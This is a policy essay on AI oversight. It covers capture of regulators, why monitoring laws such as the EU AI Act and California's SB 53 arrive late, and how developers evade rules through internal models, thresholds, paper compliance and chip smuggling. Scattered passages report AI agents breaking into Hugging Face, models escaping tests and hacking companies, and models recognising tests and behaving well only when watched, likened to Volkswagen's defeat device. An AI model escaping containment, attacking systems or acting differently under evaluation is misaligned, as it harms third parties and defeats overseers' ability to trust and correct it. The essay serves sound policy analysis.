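### What has worked in finance and nuclear power

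A **cooling-off period** stops officials from going straight to work for a company they oversaw. In the United States, senior bank examiners must wait a year. The evidence on whether the revolving door corrupts bank supervision is mixed. David Lucca, Amit Seru and Francesco Trebbi found in 2014 that more bank regulators left for private jobs when enforcement was strict, which suggests that banks were paying for expertise more than rewarding leniency. The patent study, however, suggests that companies do reward leniency.

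A long wait would also make hiring harder. An evaluator on the top government salary of $195,200 who could earn $500,000 at a developer would give up about $600,000 by staying two more years. A one-year ban covering only the companies the evaluator personally examined seems a reasonable start, perhaps with some pay during the wait. Somebody would also have to enforce the ban, and one of Wei and colleagues' interviewees said that government ethics offices often don't know enough about AI companies to recognise a conflict of interest.

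**Rotation** brings in people who haven't yet got used to a company's habits. For AI supervisors, Peter Wills suggests a limit of five years or less, shorter than the nuclear commission's traditional seven. But rotation wouldn't have helped at Davis-Besse, where officials at headquarters agreed to the delay. There are also so few frontier developers that a supervisor who moves from one to another brings knowledge of a rival's secrets. The new supervisor then needs months to learn how the company works.

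**Review by a second team** has better evidence behind it. Federal and state supervisors take turns examining many state-chartered American banks on a fixed schedule. In a 2014 study, Sumit Agarwal and colleagues found that federal supervisors downgraded the same banks almost twice as often as state supervisors did. A tougher rating isn't always more accurate, but states with more lenient supervisors had more bank failures. For AI, a second team could repeat a sample of the first team's tests from the original records, without seeing the first team's conclusions. The second team should belong to another agency if possible, since two teams with the same boss may face the same pressure.

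**Public funding** removes a company's power to withhold fees, though legislators who accept campaign money from the industry would still control the budget. A company's ability to choose its overseer may matter more. In an experiment with factories in the Indian state of Gujarat, Esther Duflo and colleagues assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and had other teams recheck some of their pollution readings. Those auditors were 80% less likely than ordinary ones to report falsely that a factory met the limit, and the factories cut their pollution. The experiment changed several things, so it can't isolate the effect of the funding. But a government could copy the whole arrangement for AI auditors fairly easily, by charging each developer a fixed fee and choosing the auditor itself.

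**Publication** lets outsiders notice when an overseer keeps giving a company more time. The nuclear commission publishes most of its inspection reports, but American bank supervisors keep their ratings secret, so the public learned about Silicon Valley Bank's 31 unresolved warnings only after the bank failed. An AI overseer couldn't publish instructions for attacking a water utility, but it could publish the number and age of each developer's unresolved serious findings.

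Cultural capture is the hardest kind to prevent. Many of Wei and colleagues' interviewees thought targeted measures against it wouldn't work, although hiring people from varied backgrounds might help. Nguyen and colleagues propose making evaluation a career in itself, instead of a step towards a job at a developer, through conflict-of-interest rules and scholarships that require some years of public service. Evaluators would then care about the good opinion of colleagues outside the companies.

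## Why monitoring rules arrive late or not at all

Industry influence is one reason Congress still has no law on frontier AI. Rules also come late because legislators disagree, companies want notice before new duties begin, and new offices take months to hire staff.

Delay is the time between recognising that a rule is needed and having one that works. It can build up at four stages, and the EU's rules on general-purpose models went through all of them.

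| Stage | What has to happen | EU rules on general-purpose models |
|---|---|---|
| Agreeing | Decision-makers accept that a rule is needed and settle roughly what it should do | April 2021 to December 2023 |
| Legislating | The text becomes law | In force in August 2024 |
| Starting | Duties and powers take effect | Duties in August 2025, enforcement powers in August 2026 |
| Staffing | An office has the people and equipment to use its powers | 36 people in the safety unit in July 2026, with more hiring planned |

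The EU used some of these years to improve its law. The Commission's 2021 draft had no specific rules for general-purpose models, and negotiators added them later, so a law passed sooner might have left out frontier developers altogether. Time spent improving a rule is deliberation, unlike the delay when a finished bill waits a year for a vote and comes out unchanged.

The year between the start of the duties and the start of the powers was partly useful, since companies had to prepare documents they had never needed before. But OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face three weeks before the powers began. Brando Benifei, who helped lead the European Parliament's work on the Act, complained that the EU had learned of the attack from a company blog post, according to *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (Gao, 2026), a Chinese news report on the Act's enforcement.

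### Waiting for evidence

A legislature that acts before anyone understands a technology may write a bad rule. If it waits until the harm is obvious, companies will have built their products and habits around having no rule, and changing them will cost much more. David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology, described this problem in 1980. Ziosi (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, calls the AI version an "evidence dilemma".

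In 2024, California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have required developers of the largest models to write safety plans, be able to shut their models down and, from 2026, hire outside auditors. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on September 29. He objected in his veto message that it covered only very large and expensive models, although smaller, specialised ones might be just as dangerous. He wanted rules based on evidence, so he asked a group of experts for advice, and exactly a year after the veto he signed another bill, SB 53.

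Newsom's objection to regulating models by size was reasonable, but SB 53 has the same weakness. It uses SB 1047's starting threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP and puts its strictest duties on companies with high revenue. The extra year mostly produced a less demanding law. SB 53 doesn't require outside audits or a way to shut a model down, and it gives developers 15 days to report most incidents instead of the 72 hours SB 1047 proposed.

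SB 53 passed, New York and Illinois followed its example, and it will generate evidence for later rules, which Ziosi gives as its purpose. Some of the year after the SB 1047 veto was therefore spent on deliberation. But most of SB 1047 would have applied from January 2025, so California also lost a year of incident reports.

Officials need reports to get the evidence they lack, so that lack is a poor reason to delay reporting rules, even though it is a good reason to hesitate over a ban or a licensing requirement.

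### Waiting for standards

The AI Act has separate rules for "high-risk" systems, such as software that ranks job applicants. These rules were due to start on August 2, 2026, but the EU delayed them to December 2, 2027. For AI inside regulated products, such as medical devices, it moved the start date from August 2, 2027 to August 2, 2028.

The Commission's main reason was that the technical standards weren't ready. A standard can tell a company how to test hiring software for bias, and a company that follows it can presume it meets the legal requirement. The Commission had asked Europe's standards bodies to finish the standards by April 2025, but the technology and the drafting both proved too complicated for that timetable.

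This is a better reason than Newsom's, especially for small companies that can't afford to work out for themselves what an "appropriate" level of accuracy is. But the EU could have kept the original date for duties that need no standard, such as entering high-risk systems in a public database. Officials would then at least have known which hiring systems were on the market. Until December 2027, a rejected applicant has to rely on older laws against discrimination and misuse of personal data.

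The missing standards also don't explain why national governments were late to name contact points for enforcement, since naming an office requires no technical standard. Each member state had to name one by August 2, 2025, but by March 2026 only eight of the 27 had told the Commission they had, according to Gao. The delay matters much more for hiring software, which national authorities will oversee, than for frontier models, which are the AI Office's responsibility.

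### Fear of falling behind China

In Washington, opponents of new rules often bring up China. Ted Cruz, the Republican chairman of the Senate Commerce Committee, describes AI as an economic and ideological race (Roll Call, *Congress continues back-seat role as AI execs feted at White House*, 2026). President Trump promised on September 29 never to "stifle" AI, but added that "we're leading by a lot" (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, *Trump vows to never 'stifle' AI as he gathers with tech executives*, 2026).

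If the United States is far ahead, it has time for a short check. On the day of Trump's promise, Cruz blocked a bill from Senator Mark Warner that would have given a federal safety board access to new models at least 45 days before release. The best score on Epoch AI's Capabilities Index has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024. At that rate, it rises by less than two points in 45 days, and a developer can train its next model while it waits. Sending officials a quarterly report takes even less time from development.

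Trump also wrote in September that China would do "absolutely nothing" to stand in AI's way (post linked in Solender, 2026, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*). But China already requires security assessments of public chatbots, though much of the checking is for political content.

The China argument is much stronger against limits on the pace of development than against monitoring. If American developers had to keep to 10 points a year while Chinese ones improved by 14, the American lead would shrink by four points a year. A senator worried about China therefore has a reason to reject such limits and still support monitoring. John Thune, the Republican majority leader, took roughly this position when he said that Congress could put guardrails around the most serious threats without harming America's position in the race (Associated Press' *Tech CEOs call for AI regulation*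 (2026)).

### Washington against the states

Congress has also spent much of the past two years arguing about preemption, in which a federal law overrides state laws on the same matter. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on state AI rules from a budget bill. In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan published a draft of the Great American AI Act, which would have overridden state laws on AI development for three years but not state laws on its use.

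A bipartisan draft AI bill would preempt state laws for three years. Brad Carson, the president of Americans for Responsible Innovation, called preemption a "generational mistake" and argued that the draft would turn the states' current minimum into a federal maximum (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). Industry and labour groups also opposed the draft, according to Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*. In September, Senate negotiators were working on a different bill that would let the federal government block unsafe models and would also override state laws (Stan, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, 2026).

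Supporters of preemption want to spare companies a "patchwork" of conflicting state rules, but few states have laws on frontier models so far. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from AEI, a think tank that generally favours free markets, counts three: California, New York and Illinois. Their definitions of a critical safety incident match, and a company can meet both California's and New York's deadlines by reporting every such incident within 72 hours, or sooner if lives are in danger.

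More states could pass conflicting laws, and a single national rule would be simpler, which is a reason to pass a federal law soon. But disagreement over whether a federal law should override state laws (preemption) has probably helped to delay it, because many Republicans want preemption in any bill while many Democrats and safety groups reject it. Dropping preemption removes that objection but may lose Republican support. Trahan's November revision of the FRONTIER Act leaves stronger state laws in place, and Hashim and colleagues note that Obernolte, who led the July version with her, isn't formally a sponsor of the revision.

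If a federal law preempted state rules immediately but its own duties took effect 18 months later, developers would have fewer duties in the meantime than they have now.

### A new president

President Biden's executive order of October 2023 avoided the slow stages in Congress. It required developers to report their training runs above 10²⁶ FLOP, their protections for model weights, and their safety test results to the Commerce Department. In September 2024 the department's Bureau of Industry and Security proposed a detailed rule that would have made the reports quarterly. The bureau hadn't finished the rule when President Trump revoked the order on January 20, 2025, his first day back in office.

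The White House said that Biden's requirements were burdensome and would stifle innovation. That claim is hard to believe about the reports, though it may have been true of other parts of the very long order. Only a handful of companies trained models on that scale, and they already had most of the information. In June 2026, more than 16 months after the revocation, Trump issued an order inviting leading developers to submit models for government review, which suggests that his administration had come to want some of the same information.

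If the Commerce Department had finished its rule by spring 2025, officials would have had about six rounds of quarterly reports by autumn 2026. The reports would have left out most of Anthropic's 2026 models, which fall below the threshold, but officials could have asked why the company's models no longer appeared.

A president can issue an executive order quickly because it needs only one signature, but the next president can revoke it just as quickly. This is also true of the June 2026 order. A statute takes much longer, since most bills need 60 votes in the Senate, but a new president can't repeal it alone.

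### What 18 months could cost

The SAFE AI Act would be a statute, and Hashim and colleagues consider time its biggest problem. Most of its measures would start 18 months after it became law. If Congress passed it in March 2027, they would apply from September 2028. At the current trend, the best score on the Epoch Capabilities Index would meanwhile rise by

14 × 1.5 = 21 points.

Two past OpenAI models give some idea of what such a gap can mean. On Anthropic's version of the index, GPT-4o, released in May 2024, scores 127, and o3, released eleven months later, scores 149, which is 22 points higher. OpenAI reported that GPT-4o solved about 12% of the problems on a 2024 qualifying exam for the American mathematical olympiad and that o3 solved about 92%.

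The models also worked differently by then. GPT-4o usually answered straight away, while o3 reasoned at length first and could search the web or run code while reasoning. An official writing testing rules around GPT-4o would have had little reason to ask for a model's chain of thought, which within two years became the most informative signal available to overseers. A rule written for today's models could miss something equally important by the time it takes effect.

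The comparison is rough because the index measures general ability, and another 21 points could make a model far better at hacking or hardly any better. Progress may also depart from the trend.

The government could use some of the 18 months before the SAFE AI Act's duties begin to hire evaluators. The act relies on government evaluators, and CAISI is far too small to supply them. If the duties started immediately, many of the evaluators would not yet have been hired. The waiting period gives the government time to prepare if Congress funds the hiring from the first day, but it mostly just delays the duties if the money arrives in month 17.

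### What ends a stall

Warner told the Associated Press, "We never do anything until we have a holy heck moment." Some evidence supports this. In 2008, a Republican president and a Democratic Congress agreed to bail out the financial system within weeks of the worst bank failures. Solender also points to the infrastructure, semiconductor and gun laws that Congress passed in 2021 and 2022, after the pandemic and the attack on the Capitol.

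The AI incidents of summer 2026 seemed likely to have the same effect. On September 10, senators from both parties were reportedly about a week from introducing a safety bill (Gold 2026, *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill*). A day later, they were disagreeing about how far it should go (Gold 2026, *Disagreements reemerge in bipartisan AI safety talks*). On September 12, the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI called for more government oversight. Two days after that, Trump dismissed efforts to limit AI as a "conspiracy".

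In the House, eleven AI bills cleared committee over the summer, but none had reached the floor by September 17, according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026). Speaker Mike Johnson had already signalled that the House would not act before a recess that lasted until after the election. By September 29 the Senate talks had stalled as well, according to *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026).

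When Cruz blocked Warner's bill that day, he said that Congress shouldn't legislate "hastily or in a closed manner". His objection was fair for that bill, which didn't yet have a number. Warner had also asked for unanimous consent, a procedure that passes a bill without a recorded vote unless a senator objects. But the objection is a much less convincing explanation for the whole stall, because a bipartisan Senate group had published recommendations on AI in 2024 and Congress did little with them.

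The incidents weren't enough to bring about monitoring rules, probably in part because they did little visible harm to voters. The pandemic closed people's workplaces, whereas an attack on Hugging Face's servers meant little to most people. The White House accord also gave politicians an alternative to legislation. When reporters asked Johnson about regulation, he praised the companies' promises of internal and external review and didn't commit to a law.

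The incidents clearly affected the agreeing stage. When the Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs announced the SAFE AI Act, the bill's sponsors cited models that had broken out of tests and hacked other companies. Support for preemption also weakened between the House draft in June and the three main bills in December, none of which would override stronger state laws.

The November midterms may help monitoring rules pass, because Democrats will control Congress from January and Johnson and Cruz will no longer decide which bills get a vote. Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, thinks the result could bring a federal standard and tougher oversight, though it won't end the patchwork of state laws. But Democrats will still need Republican votes to reach 60 in the Senate, and overriding a Trump veto would take two-thirds of both chambers. It may be easier to attach monitoring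 rules to a bill Trump wants to sign, as supporters of chip tracking have tried to do with the annual defence bill.

The election also delays legislation, because every bill that hasn't become law expires when the old Congress ends in early January. The eleven bills will lose their committee approval, and their sponsors will have to reintroduce them.

### Losing less time

**Early emergency powers** deal with the most dangerous part of the gap. Under the SAFE AI Act, the commerce secretary could order a halt almost as soon as the law passed, but the evaluators who would find dangerous models would start later. If a developer's internal model could take over a water utility, the secretary could stop the engineers from using it only if someone told her about it. Congress could fix much of this by starting incident reports and a register of models at the same time as the emergency powers. Both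 need few staff, and the large developers already have to report incidents to California.

**Automatic start dates** prevent an agency, or an administration that dislikes a law, from delaying the law by failing to prepare for it. OpenAI's blueprint lacks this protection because compulsory testing would begin only once CAISI has enough capacity. Congress could therefore delay the tests indefinitely by underfunding CAISI.

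A deadline works better if missing it has consequences. In 1984 Congress gave the Environmental Protection Agency deadlines for deciding how companies must treat hazardous waste before burying it. If the agency missed the final deadline, the law would ban burying any waste it had not yet written rules for. Waste companies therefore had good reason to want the rules on time, and the agency largely met its deadlines. An AI law could similarly require developers to follow a strict temporary testing standard if CAISI did not publish its own within a year. The temporary standard might hold back some harmless models, so Congress would have to choose it carefully. Legislators can also move any deadline, as the EU did, but they have to do it openly, by passing another law.

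**Rules that an agency can update** help most after monitoring begins, when a threshold or test goes out of date. Starting in 2027, SB 1047 would have let a California agency change the bill's definition of a covered model. Under SB 53, a state department can only recommend changes to the legislature, so each update could take another year of argument. Federal agencies can be slow too, because they usually have to publish a draft and consider comments before changing a rule. Since a Supreme Court decision in 2024, courts no longer have to defer to an agency's reading of an unclear law, so Congress would need to explicitly grant the power to update the rules.

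An agency that can tighten a rule can usually loosen it too, and a new president may appoint people who want to. Congress could prevent this by writing minimum requirements into the statute, such as quarterly tests of each developer's best internal model, and allowing the agency only to add to them.

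## How developers can escape rules that are in force

Suppose Congress requires every frontier developer to test its best internal model each quarter and send officials the results. A developer can lawfully avoid the requirement if its best model falls just outside the law's definition. It can comply in form only by testing the right model but stopping each attempt too early to learn much. Or it can break the law by leaving its best model off its list of models. In each case, officials still don't know what the best model can do, even though the law is in force.

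Evasion here means defeating a rule's purpose while the rule is in force. Tax lawyers use the word only for lawbreaking, but lawful conduct can defeat a rule just as thoroughly. Whether the conduct is lawful matters mainly for the remedy, since a court can punish a breach but only a legislature can close a gap in a law's scope. Evasion can also be unintentional. Most of Anthropic's 2026 models fall below California's threshold, and better training methods could explain that without any wish to escape the law.

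### A developer that never releases its best model

California's SB 53 handles models that a company uses only internally better than most laws do. It defines "deploy" as making a model available to a third party (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025), so a company that keeps a model to itself never has to publish a report on it. But a large developer's safety framework must cover internal use, including the risk that a model gets around its overseers. The company must also give the state its internal risk summaries and incident reports.

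The weak point is the revenue test, as in the July version of the FRONTIER Act. A company with investors but no sales would not have to provide the framework or the summaries. It would still have to report critical incidents and avoid false statements about catastrophic risk, but the state could easily be unaware that the company had the most capable model in California.

The AI Act is much less clear. Its duties apply to general-purpose models that a company has "placed on the market", which seems to exclude internal models. In *Internal Deployment in the AI Act*, Pistillo (2025) calls this an open question and explains how the Act might cover them. Under one of the Act's recitals (the explanatory passages before the articles), a model counts as placed on the market once the developer builds it into its own AI system and puts that system into service. Putting a system into service includes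 supplying it for the company's "own use in the Union". The Act may therefore already cover an unreleased model that a developer's staff in Paris use to write code.

The Act exempts models that a company develops and uses solely for scientific research and development. A recital also exempts purely internal processes, as long as they aren't essential to a product or service for others and don't affect people's rights. Pistillo concludes that internal use could trigger the Act unless research is its only purpose. A coding model that also ranked job applicants would fail that test. A model used only to help build its successor would have a better claim to the research exemption, although this is the internal use that worries many safety researchers most.

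The EU's claim is even weaker if all the engineers work in California, though the Act can apply to systems whose output people use in the EU. The Commission will probably argue for a broad reading, since its guidelines list use in internal processes as an example of placing a model on the market. But neither guidelines nor recitals bind the courts, which would make the final decision. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reports that the inquiries into OpenAI and Anthropic have already raised the related question of whether the Act covers models that escape from a test.

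Pistillo cites METR's estimate that the best models inside companies are, on average, about two months ahead of the best public ones. OpenAI used GPT-4 internally for six months before releasing it. A duty that begins at release therefore starts months late, and it never applies to a model that the company keeps for internal use.

### Thresholds and borders

Both the European Commission (2025) guidelines and SB 53 count the cumulative computation that goes into a model, so a developer can't stay below the threshold by counting only the first stage of training.

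The rules have a gap for companies that modify someone else's model. Freshfields, a law firm, explains that the Commission treats such a company as the model's new provider if it significantly changes the model's generality, abilities or systemic risk. The Commission assumes the change is significant when the modification uses more than a third of the original training computation, which is 10²⁵ FLOP for a model trained with 3 × 10²⁵. A company might make a model much better at hacking with far less computation, and could then argue that it hadn't become the provider. Testing the modified model against the original would reveal the change, but only if somebody knows that the modified version exists.

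Moving abroad helps a developer less than Koonin suggests. The AI Act applies to anyone who offers a model in the EU, wherever they are based. SB 53 defines a frontier developer by what it has trained and doesn't mention headquarters, although courts might limit how far a state law can reach.

A developer can also withhold a model from a market, though it's hard to call this evasion without knowing the developer's reason. In June 2026 Europeans lost access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 because of a US government order, as the French AI and Digital Council's *Dependence Day?* (2026) describes, and not because of EU rules. Withholding a model also protects a region only partly. It keeps Europeans from misusing the model, but someone elsewhere can still use it to attack them, and an agent that escapes from a test in California can attack them too.

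| Situation | AI Act | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Model stays inside the company | Unsettled; depends on where and why staff use it | Framework, risk summaries and incident reports, but no public report |
| Training stays below the threshold | Commission can still designate the model | No power to add a single model |
| Developer is based elsewhere | Applies if it offers the model in the EU | Definition doesn't depend on location |
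| Developer withholds the model from that market | Applies only if another route brings the model into scope | Public report still due, on the law's wording, if any third party gets the model |

### Compliance on paper

A developer covered by a law can still tell officials very little. Uuk reports that the AI Act's most demanding duties rely on what developers declare about themselves, which is why the open letter to EU leaders in November 2026 asked for the capacity to verify those declarations.

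Checking computing power would work roughly like this. Suppose a developer declares a training run of 8 × 10²⁴ FLOP, just under the European threshold. A cloud company's invoices show that it rented 5,000 chips for 60 days. If each chip delivered 4 × 10¹⁴ useful FLOP per second, together they could have done

5,000 × (4 × 10¹⁴) × (5.2 × 10⁶ seconds) ≈ 10²⁵ FLOP.

The declaration may still be accurate, because the developer could have spent a fifth of the time on failed runs or other experiments. But an official has a good reason to ask for the training records. Test results are harder to check, since no outside company holds an invoice for them. An official would need to rerun the test or read the transcripts of every attempt, including those the developer left out of its report.

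AI agents make self-declaration even less reliable. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) points out that one company may train the model, another build the agent and a third deploy it. All three could fill in their forms truthfully without any of them describing what the agent does.

SB 53 also lets developers redact the documents they publish to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. The law limits this slightly by requiring the developer to describe the kind of redaction and keep the full text for five years, so a prosecutor could later compare the two versions. Incident reports and internal risk summaries are exempt from California's public records law, so the public can't use it to obtain them. From 2027 the state will publish yearly incident totals without naming companies.

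The first public dispute over compliance with SB 53 began about five weeks after the law took effect. In February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said it was the first model to reach the "high" level of cybersecurity risk in the company's safety framework. For models at that level, the framework calls for safeguards against deceiving people or sabotaging safety research. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had released the model without those safeguards.

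*OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reports that OpenAI denied breaking the law. The company said the safeguards were necessary only if a model could also work independently for long periods, which it believed this one couldn't do. It conceded that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and that it had no definitive test for such independence, so it relied on substitute tests and its own experts' judgement. Nathan Calvin of Encode replied that the wording didn't look ambiguous to him. The attorney general's office would neither confirm nor deny that it was investigating.

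The ambiguity gives OpenAI only limited protection. SB 53 excuses a false statement that was reasonable and made in good faith, but it has no such exception to the separate duty to follow the framework. If OpenAI's explanation changed what the framework required, the law also required it to publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. A court would still have to decide what OpenAI's original wording meant.

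In the EU, the clearest complaint about formal compliance concerns timing, as with OpenAI's report on the German wiki. Officials can hardly prove that such a report was late until they settle when the reporting period began.

### Chips that don't match the records

Breaches are easiest to describe for hardware. Megaspeed, a Singapore company, split off from a Chinese gaming business in 2023. The New York Times' *A Mystery C.E.O. and Billions in Sales* reports that Megaspeed's Malaysian subsidiary quickly bought nearly $2 billion of Nvidia's most advanced products. The chips went to data centres in Malaysia and Indonesia that appeared to serve customers in China over the internet, though serving them this way wasn't necessarily illegal.

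Megaspeed allegedly sent some of the chips on to China itself, in breach of US export law. US officials noticed that its imports didn't match the capacity of the data centres it had disclosed, Tom's Hardware reports. Singapore's government confirmed an investigation, and US agencies were also examining the case. Neither the investigations nor the mismatch proves that Megaspeed broke the law. Some chips might have been in storage, waiting for a building with enough power. Nvidia denies that the company has any ties to China, according to Tom's Hardware's *Singapore company allegedly helped China smuggle $2 billion worth of Nvidia AI*.

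In a larger case, US prosecutors in March 2026 charged Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw, a co-founder of the server maker Supermicro, with running a $2.5 billion scheme to send servers to China through a sham company in Southeast Asia. He has pleaded not guilty, and prosecutors didn't name Supermicro itself in the case, Fortune (2026) reports. Bloomberg's *US Said to Suspect Nvidia Chips Smuggled to Alibaba Via Thailand* (2026) cites unnamed sources who say officials suspect that a Bangkok company took part and that Alibaba, which develops the Qwen models, was one of several final customers.

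These cases concern export law, but the same missing chips would undermine monitoring, because an inspector who relied on a register of declared data centres would not see them. C4ADS (2026), a research group that investigates illicit networks, traced 56 restricted Nvidia chips to Chinese universities and research institutions, which had paid $1.7 million, or about $30,000 per chip. At that price, $2 billion would buy roughly 65,000 chips, which could reach the American threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP in about 45 days at the speed assumed above.

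A new rule can also turn lawful avoidance into a breach. A remote service for Chinese companies that was lawful in 2025 could now violate the licensing rule of November 2026.

### What Volkswagen's official test missed

In September 2015 Volkswagen admitted that it had installed software in its diesel cars that recognised the official laboratory test. The cars kept their nitrogen oxide emissions within the legal limit during the test but emitted up to 40 times as much on the road. About 11 million cars worldwide had the software, and the company had sold such cars in the United States for about six years.

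The regulators' routine test missed this because the carmaker knew exactly what the test involved. A nonprofit, the International Council on Clean Transportation, uncovered it by paying researchers at West Virginia University to measure cars' emissions during ordinary driving. The nonprofit had expected American diesels to be clean and hoped to use them as an example for Europe. Two Volkswagens far exceeded the emissions limit on the road but passed in a California state laboratory.

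The researchers published their results in May 2014. Volkswagen spent more than a year blaming technical faults, and it recalled cars for a repair that didn't solve the problem. It confessed only after regulators kept testing and threatened to withhold approval for its 2016 models. In 2017 it pleaded guilty to charges that included obstruction of justice and agreed to pay $4.3 billion in penalties.

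AI developers also know many of the tests their models will face, and models can recognise a test without anyone having designed them to. That makes guilt harder to establish than it was at Volkswagen, where engineers wrote software to recognise the test. If a model behaves well only when tested, its developer may not have expected this either. But if the developer noticed and still told officials that the test was reliable, that statement would be false.

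The comparison is least encouraging for internal models. The researchers needed only some portable equipment and a few cars, which anyone could buy or rent. Outsiders can similarly observe how a public model behaves in everyday use, but they can't test an unreleased one. The discovery would have to come from an embedded assessor, an official with compulsory access or an employee.

### What the countermeasures leave open

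Unannounced requests work best against selective reporting. If an official asks in the morning for every transcript from a particular test by evening, the company has little time to choose the flattering ones. But the official has to know that the test took place, and some decisions leave no record. Financial firms must keep their staff's business messages to preserve such records, and since 2021 American regulators have fined them more than $2 billion because staff used private messaging apps. Even a firm that follows this rule can't record a conversation in the corridor. A request also achieves little if the company can show that the law doesn't cover the model.

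Comparing independent records is the best way to find hidden hardware. C4ADS used Chinese government records, Southeast Asian trade data and company records, none of which a single smuggler controlled. It identified 50 shipments that went through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and China between 2023 and 2025. Officials could compare AI developers' chip purchases with their electricity bills and cloud invoices. Comparing records is much less useful for exposing a misleading safety test, because nearly all the evidence is inside the company.

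Employees have access to that evidence. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) protects them from retaliation, requires large developers to set up an anonymous internal reporting channel, and lets an employee who wins a lawsuit recover legal fees, but it offers no reward for reporting. An analysis for the California State Assembly notes that legislators also removed contractors from the protection, although outside firms build some of the tests.

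The US Securities and Exchange Commission pays whistleblowers 10 to 30% of the penalties it collects in cases worth more than $1 million, and in 2023 it awarded one person $279 million. The same program would achieve little in California at present, because the maximum penalty for a violation of SB 53 is $1 million, just short of qualifying. Even if it did qualify, a 30% reward would be $300,000, less than many AI engineers earn in a year. In the EU, 10% of a €600 million fine would be €60 million, which might persuade someone to risk their career. Rewards could also attract weak claims, and they wouldn't encourage people to report developers who avoid the rules lawfully, since there would be no penalty to share.

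Penalties for false statements have the same problem of size. California's legislators originally proposed a maximum of $10 million, according to the Assembly's analysis. A higher fine would deter more lies, but only among companies that expect to be caught, and Volkswagen evidently did not expect to be. It could also make honest companies write less, because a short, vague report contains fewer statements that might prove false. Regulators can counter this by asking specific questions, such as how many attempts the model made and how many succeeded.

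None of these measures stops lawful avoidance. To prevent it, legislators have to change what triggers the duty. They could attach the duty to training or internal use instead of release, and they could let officials add a dangerous model that falls below the threshold, which the AI Act already allows. A broader law would still miss a developer that trained and used its model entirely in a country without such rules, and officials elsewhere might learn of the model only when it attacked something.
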